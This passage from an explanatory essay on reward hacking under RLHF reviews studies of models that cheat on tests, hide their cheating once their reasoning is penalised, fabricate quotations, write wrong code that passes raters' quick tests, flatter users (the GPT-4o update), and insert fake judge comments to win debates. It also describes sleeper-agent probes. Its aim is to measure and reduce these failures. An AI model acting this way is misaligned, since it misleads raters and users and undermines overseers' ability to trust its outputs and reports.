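The experiments don't cleanly separate selection without intent from deliberate manipulation. Researchers told every model to persuade, including those whose replies the reward model picked, and supplied the strategies that a planner would have had to choose for itself. The reward model only chose among finished replies and didn't change the persuading model's weights, so its gains could not build up over rounds of training. It also could compare replies only within one strategy, which is why Hackenburg and colleagues consider its effect a likely lower bound. Changing someone's opinion on a political issue is also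 different from getting a rater to approve a wrong answer. The results do show that selection and instructed strategies had effects of similar size in this setting.

### How selection can produce planning

The distinction blurs further in models that write out their reasoning before answering. Let $z$ be the reasoning and $y$ the answer. The policy gradient then contains

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi(z,y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi(z\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x,z)$$

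When an answer scores well, the first term makes the reasoning behind it more probable, even if nobody rated the reasoning itself. Suppose 2% of a policy's answers follow reasoning about what the rater will check, and raters approve 70% of these answers and 55% of the rest. If the score is the approval rate, ideal training raises that 2% share to about 8% with $\beta$ at 0.1, and to 29% with $\beta$ at 0.05. Selection without intent has then made planning more common, much as evolution produced animals that can plan.

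Some of this reasoning is harmless. A writer who considers what the reader needs is also predicting someone's reaction, and a model that infers that a question calls for a short answer may just be doing the task it was given. The reasoning becomes a problem when the model uses it to find what the rater will miss.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes exploits as escalating through four levels. At the first, a policy exaggerates surface features such as length or flattery. At the second, it takes shortcuts, such as fabricating its reasoning, that score as well as real work. At the third, it exploits the judge's biases, and at the fourth, it tampers with the tests or tools used to evaluate it. The survey argues that as exploits escalate, a policy can learn to treat the evaluator as separate from the task. A policy needs no representation of the rater to reach the first level,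 though one often helps at the third. The ordering is a hypothesis about how exploits develop, and a policy could reach the third level by selection alone.

### Evidence of reasoning about graders

According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found that reasoning about the grader became more common during a reinforcement learning run meant to improve the capabilities of OpenAI's o3. The paper also cites Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that advanced models trained on programming tasks stated in their reasoning that they intended to cheat. Programs can check much of this kind of work, so the findings are stronger evidence about graders in general than about human raters.

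Developers can't safely treat a model's silence about cheating as a sign that it has stopped. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

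If these figures all refer to the same kind of cheating, there were 126 cases by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model did not mention rose from 11 to about 46. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned its cheating about as often throughout, so the penalty probably made it mention cheating less often.

### Whether the reasoning matters

Explicit attempts to game a grader are still uncommon in some settings. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon tried to game its grading only in rare cases during training. Rarity at one point is only limited reassurance, because the o3 result concerns a trend, and reasoning that starts out rare can spread if it wins more reward.

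A stronger objection is that the reasoning may not affect the answer. Williams and Carroll trained models without private reasoning, then let them write it, and found that it mostly justified the harmful habits that training had already rewarded. Even a plain statement such as "this will get a high reward" could describe the model's motive or be a loose way of saying that the answer is good.

If cheating continued in Google's run while the model wrote less about it, the model may never have needed the written reasoning, or it may still have relied on the same considerations without writing them down. The second explanation is harder to dismiss because, as Cheng notes, Gemini models have more control over what they write in their reasoning than OpenAI's do. Looking inside the model doesn't yet settle such questions, since Wen's team found that a probe able to detect planted deception missed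 deception that arose from training on approval.

A better test is to change what the model believes about the grader and see what it does, much like telling it that someone will open the citations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* applies this test to four versions of o3 without safety training, saved between the early and late stages of the run. If reinforcement learning is the main cause of reward-seeking, later versions should respond more strongly to their beliefs about the grader. Such a response would show that these beliefs affect the output, whatever the model writes in its reasoning.

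## Measuring exploitation by comparing approval with verified correctness

Developers can test whether misleading answers deceive raters without knowing why the model produces them. They first verify the correctness of outputs from the reference policy and the trained policy, then ask raters to judge those outputs and check whether approval has risen more than the change in correctness can explain.

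### Splitting a rise in approval

Let $c$ be the share of outputs that are correct, and let $t$ be the share of correct outputs that raters approve. Let $f$ be the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that they approve. Total approval is then

$$A=c\,t+(1-c)\,f$$

Write $\Delta$ for the change in a quantity during training and a bar for the average of its values before and after. The change in approval splits exactly into three parts:

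$$\Delta A=(\bar t-\bar f)\,\Delta c+\bar c\,\Delta t+(1-\bar c)\,\Delta f$$

The first part comes from better work, because raters approve correct outputs more often than wrong ones. The second comes from raters recognising correct outputs more reliably, perhaps because the explanations are clearer. The third comes from more convincing errors. In the earlier example, approval rose by 22 points, about 13 from better work and 9 from more convincing errors, but a developer who measured only approval would count all 22 as progress.

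The false positive rate can also rise without any answer becoming more convincing. Suppose a policy gets 30 easy questions and 30 hard ones wrong. Raters approve 20% of its wrong answers to the easy questions and 60% of those to the hard ones, so the false positive rate is 40%. Training then teaches the policy to answer 25 of the easy questions correctly and changes nothing else. The false positive rate rises to 54% because 30 of the 35 remaining wrong answers are to hard questions, but raters approved the same share of answers to those 35 questions before training.

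Researchers can avoid this false alarm by comparing the reference and trained policies only on questions that both get wrong. This comparison leaves out questions that only the trained policy gets wrong, which could include some of the worst exploits.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures the risk of relying on approved answers. It defines "false trust" as the share of approved answers that are wrong, or $(1-c)f/A$. Participants were paid for accurate judgments but still accepted more answers as correct when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. False trust and the false positive rate can move in opposite directions. In the worked example, false trust fell from 27% to 10% while the false positive rate nearly doubled, because wrong answers became much rarer.

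### Timed raters on questions with known answers

Wen and colleagues used about 150 hours of human judgments to measure these quantities before and after RLHF. Their reading task came from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had established which answer was right. The programming task came from APPS, a collection of difficult coding problems. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem, and problems had 34 tests on average.

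The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters using PPO. For the reading task, they tried a task-specific reward model, trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments in an earlier study, and a general one, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they used a rule to imitate the raters. Raters in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the rule rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in APPS. The rule matched raters' verdicts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two raters and 0.49 between raters and the full set of tests.

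Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Raters didn't know which version of the model had produced an output, and they never saw the same question twice. They gave their confidence that the output was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

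For each comparison, the team sampled 250 questions. The two versions were both right on about 100 of them and both wrong on about another 100, and the false positive rates are based on the questions both got wrong.

| Setting | Rise in approval | Rater error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
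| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. That makes it possible to estimate which outputs received the extra approval. The raters' error rate, $E$, counts wrong outputs that they approved and correct ones that they rejected, so

$$A+E=c+2(1-c)f$$

If $c$ stays the same, the share of all outputs that are wrong but approved, $(1-c)f$, rises by half of the combined rise in $A$ and $E$. By this estimate, the share of programs that were wrong but approved rose by about 14 points, while the share that were correct and approved did not rise. With the general reward model, the share of answers that were wrong but approved rose by 8.4 points, and the share that were correct and approved rose by 1.0. With the task-specific reward model, the first share rose by 10.8 points and the second fell by 4.8, so raters had become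 worse at recognising good answers as well as bad ones. If correctness had risen by two points, each estimate for wrong outputs would be only one point lower.

Carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the rise in raters' errors. Raters used their full three minutes on the reading answers from both versions of the model. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests for them. A few gullible people can't explain the result either, since error rates rose for 71% and 76% of raters in the two reading settings and for 90% in programming. The researchers had also dismissed applicants who blindly agreed with the model or made careless mistakes, keeping 35 of 45 for reading and 10 of 20 for programming. With only ten people, the programming result was only just statistically significant across raters ($p=0.049$).

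The team also trained models on verified correctness, using the known answers and the full set of tests. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the flawed rewards. Reinforcement learning as such therefore didn't cause most of the increase in false positives under the flawed rewards.

### How the outputs misled people

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. For a question about open-access journals, it supported the wrong answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The untrained version's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. It also contradicted itself, in one case defending answer A and then switching to B. The trained version argued consistently for whichever answer it had chosen. Some of the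 trained version's arguments contained subtle errors about cause and effect. Others quoted real passages selectively, which can mislead even a rater who looks up the quotation.

The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that passed all of the three to five tests a rater typically tried, while wrong programs from the untrained model usually failed the first test. In one pair, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the APPS tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, yet the rater recognized only the untrained model's program as wrong. The trained model's programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters had to rely on tests instead of reading the code. They contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

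These programs fit the account of selection well. The reward was based on two easy tests, so training favoured programs that passed easy tests, and the raters' own easy tests then missed the same errors. The reward did not use the raters' tests, so an exploit learned against a stand-in for the raters transferred to real people.

Wen's team then tried to detect the wrong outputs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. Researchers at Anthropic had built one that could pick out the bad programs of a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. It scored 99.3% on a scale where guessing gets 50%. Wen's team improved the method and searched over many settings, but on the model trained with RLHF it did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that the sleeper agent has an internal sign of its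 trigger that the probe can find, whereas a policy that has only learned what passes easy tests may have nothing inside it that marks a program as wrong.

### Stories with the endings cut off

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the reading experiment made exploitation almost inevitable. Carroll also co-wrote the study of simulated users described earlier, so he takes the danger seriously. The team reran Wen's code because they planned to build on it. The score rose and correctness fell slightly, as in the original. But each trained model chose a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting checkpoint supplied with the code already chose B 88.5% of the time, which Wen's team hadn't known.

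The reason was in the code, which cut each story during training to fit a limit of 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one was still enough to answer the question. GPT-4o judged it insufficient for 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. These judgments are probably reliable, since GPT-4o could answer over 90% of the questions from the full stories.

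The reward models had even less information. During policy training, they received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but never the story. The task-specific reward model had also been trained on human judgments without the stories, so it could learn which arguments sound right but had no way to check them. Because the policy usually couldn't determine the answer and the reward model couldn't check it, training could improve little except the policy's persuasiveness. This resembles the earlier example of questions too hard for the policy ever to answer correctly.

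The critics corrected the general reward model's setup in three ways. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts. They also rewrote the prompts to have the policy reason before answering and to tell the reward model to distrust quotations that didn't match the story.

| Run | Story during training | Accuracy | Did the score rise while accuracy fell? |
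|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Cut for the policy, hidden from the reward model | About 52% to about 50% | Yes |
| New model and prompts only | Cut for the policy, hidden from the reward model | Close to chance | No |
| All repairs | Complete for both | 49% to 72% | No |

The last row is strong evidence that the missing text kept Wen's policy from improving. The middle row is harder to interpret. The critics count a run as reward hacking only if the score rises and accuracy falls. But if the score rises while accuracy stays close to chance, correct answers can't explain much of the gain, and the arguments for wrong answers may well have become more convincing. In Wen's main finding, too, approval rose while correctness stayed level. Only human raters could settle whether the same thing happened here, and the critics didn't recruit any.

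We also can't tell from the fully repaired run whether the remaining errors became more convincing. If the false positive rate had risen as much as in the original run, from 47% to 70%, wrong but approved answers would still have fallen from about 24% of all answers to 20%, because so many more answers were right. The repaired policy would then be safer for someone who trusts it, but harder for a rater to correct because the rater would miss a larger share of its errors.

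### The reply and what remains of the result

Wen's team replied in the version of the critique posted online in December 2025. They said they used flawed reward models deliberately, to see what flawed supervision does to people, and that nobody had prompted, fine-tuned or rewarded the model to deceive human evaluators. They said they withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long article. They added that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

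The point about limited supervision has some merit, since raters often see only part of the situation, as with the robot hand. But the raters in the experiment had the passage and three minutes to search it, so the reward model was a poor imitation of them. The earlier studies that the reply cites as precedents gave their judges help, including a tool that verified quotations. A rater's lack of time also doesn't justify hiding the passage from the policy. The critics also object that the original paper described its pipeline as standard without mentioning either choice.

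The critique has its own limits, most of which it acknowledges. It reran one of the three settings, and each run took eight expensive processors about three days. It didn't separate the effects of the new model and the new prompts. It also didn't repeat the human study, reasoning that a policy has to exploit its reward model before it can exploit people in the same way.

The programming task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The critics suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code, but say they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. Nobody has rerun the task without these limits.

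The human measurements are still valid. In all three settings, people approved more wrong outputs after training, on matched questions and with no less effort. This is good evidence that exploits learned against a flawed stand-in for human raters can also work on real raters, even if nobody asks for deception. The reading results no longer support any estimate of how often this happens in a well-built pipeline, because the policy had so little chance to succeed without exploits. The programming result is more reliable, although its reward was a deliberately crude rule and not a model fitted to human ratings.

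### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The critics accept that training on feedback from users, rather than paid annotators, has already misled people in a real product. Their general point fits an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said the update had made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous" because it relied too much on short-term feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

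OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The resulting model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

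Before release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users who had the old version. Those who tried the new model seemed to like it. Its scores on the company's standard tests were also generally good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned with its tone and style and didn't mention sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

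OpenAI had measured $A$ in the formula but not $f$. Thumbs-up reactions helped train the model, and similar reactions from similar people helped evaluate it, so a preference for being agreed with would raise both the training reward and the evaluation scores. The testers' unease was closer to an independent check, because they compared the model with a written standard of behaviour as well as with their own taste.

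The case is more useful as a warning than as a measurement. OpenAI published no figures for approval, correctness or sycophancy, and it called its explanation an early assessment. Several changes were released together, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the shift came from the new reward signal. Much of the harm also involved encouragement and emotional support, for which "correct" is hard to define. OpenAI has since said it will treat such behaviour as grounds for blocking a release even when user tests look good, and it is adding tests for sycophancy.

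### A weak grader against a stronger panel

For open-ended answers, researchers can use a stronger grader in place of verified correctness. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI trained models to answer medical and scientific questions. The answers were scored with rubrics, which are weighted checklists written for each question. A medical rubric might give points for naming a drug's main side effects. During training, one language model decided which criteria an answer met. Afterwards, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the same answers against the same criteria.

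The researchers looked only at points that the policy had just learned to win. At each checkpoint, 25 training steps apart, let $N_k=1$ if the training grader credits criterion $k$ now but didn't at the previous checkpoint. Let $J_k=1$ if all three members of the panel say that the answer doesn't meet it. With $w_k$ the weight of the criterion, the exploitation rate is

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k\,N_k\,J_k}{\sum_k w_k\,N_k}$$

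This measure is a version of false trust that counts only new approvals. It is a cautious estimate, as far as the panel can be trusted, because all three members must reject a criterion.

| Training grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of medical training with the weak grader, the whole panel rejected nearly two-thirds of the newly won points. Yet on answers from the untrained model, the weak grader had agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and wrongly credited only about 10%. Training reinforced answers that triggered those mistakes. The pattern also appeared in policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and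 had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

The weak grader often gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, or credited claims that an answer only implied. It also accepted answers that were on the right topic but missed the specific point. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but about a seventh as often. Training seemed mostly to produce more of the answers that both graders already tended to misgrade, rather than new ways of exploiting them.

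The panel's verdict also depended on whether it used the rubric. When its members used the rubric to compare answers from the strong grader's medical run with the untrained model's, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or other faults. Even a grader that applied the rubric perfectly would have rewarded the longer answers.

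Mahmoud and colleagues stress that the panel is not ground truth. It agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as experts agree with one another, but it may miss the same errors as the graders it checks. The study used no human raters during training, so it measures how a policy exploits one language model, as judged by three others.

### When no one can verify the answer

All of these measurements require a way to check correctness that is more reliable than the raters' judgment. Developers have one for school mathematics and for programs with thorough tests. They use human ratings mainly where they lack one, such as for advice, research or long documents that nobody has time to check.

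Even a good check can hide exploits that fool both it and the raters. Suppose that 60 of 100 outputs are correct and that raters approve 20 of the 40 wrong ones, a false positive rate of 50%. If the check mistakenly counts 10 of those 20 as correct, correctness appears to be 70% and the measured false positive rate is 10 out of 30, or 33%. If training makes such errors more common, the developer will see correctness improve. The known answers for QuALITY also came from people, who had unlimited time, so the comparison there is between hurried readers and careful ones.

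Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, illustrate the problem using mathematics questions with known answers, which they concealed from the training process. At Google DeepMind, they trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family to convince a weaker one, Flash Lite, that its solutions were right. They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which in the notation used here is

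$$\mathrm{MCC}=(t-f)\sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-c)}{A\,(1-A)}}$$

The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that approves right and wrong answers equally often. During training, the reward kept rising while the coefficient fell. Accuracy peaked at about 73% and then declined. The model learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's own evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

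The researchers could see where accuracy peaked because they had the known answers. A developer without them would see only the rising reward and couldn't tell when to stop. Kenton and colleagues therefore looked for a method that doesn't depend on stopping in time. They also trained the same model to play a critic, rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at about 75% and stayed near there, compared with 77% for a model trained directly on the known answers. But the critic could exploit the judge too, winning almost every time by writing at length when it had no word limit. The researchers also warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones on questions without a clear answer.

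Mahmoud's team found a warning sign that requires no outside check once a rubric exists. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrowed during training, which suggests that the policy was absorbing the rubric's criteria. With the weak grader, the narrowing stopped or reversed within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the training score kept rising. Developers can use this signal to detect when a policy has stopped learning the rubric, but not to judge whether the rubric has the right criteria.

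A few expert verdicts can help a lot if developers use them on outputs that training is likely to favour, as Dandapanthula and colleagues did in the experiments mentioned earlier. In their sycophancy task, ideal training against a judge that rewarded agreement raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on typical answers left the error rate above 33%, while the same number of well-chosen labels reduced it to 2.1%. But for their clinical notes, even the reference verdicts came from a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, because the researchers couldn't get physicians to review thousands of notes.
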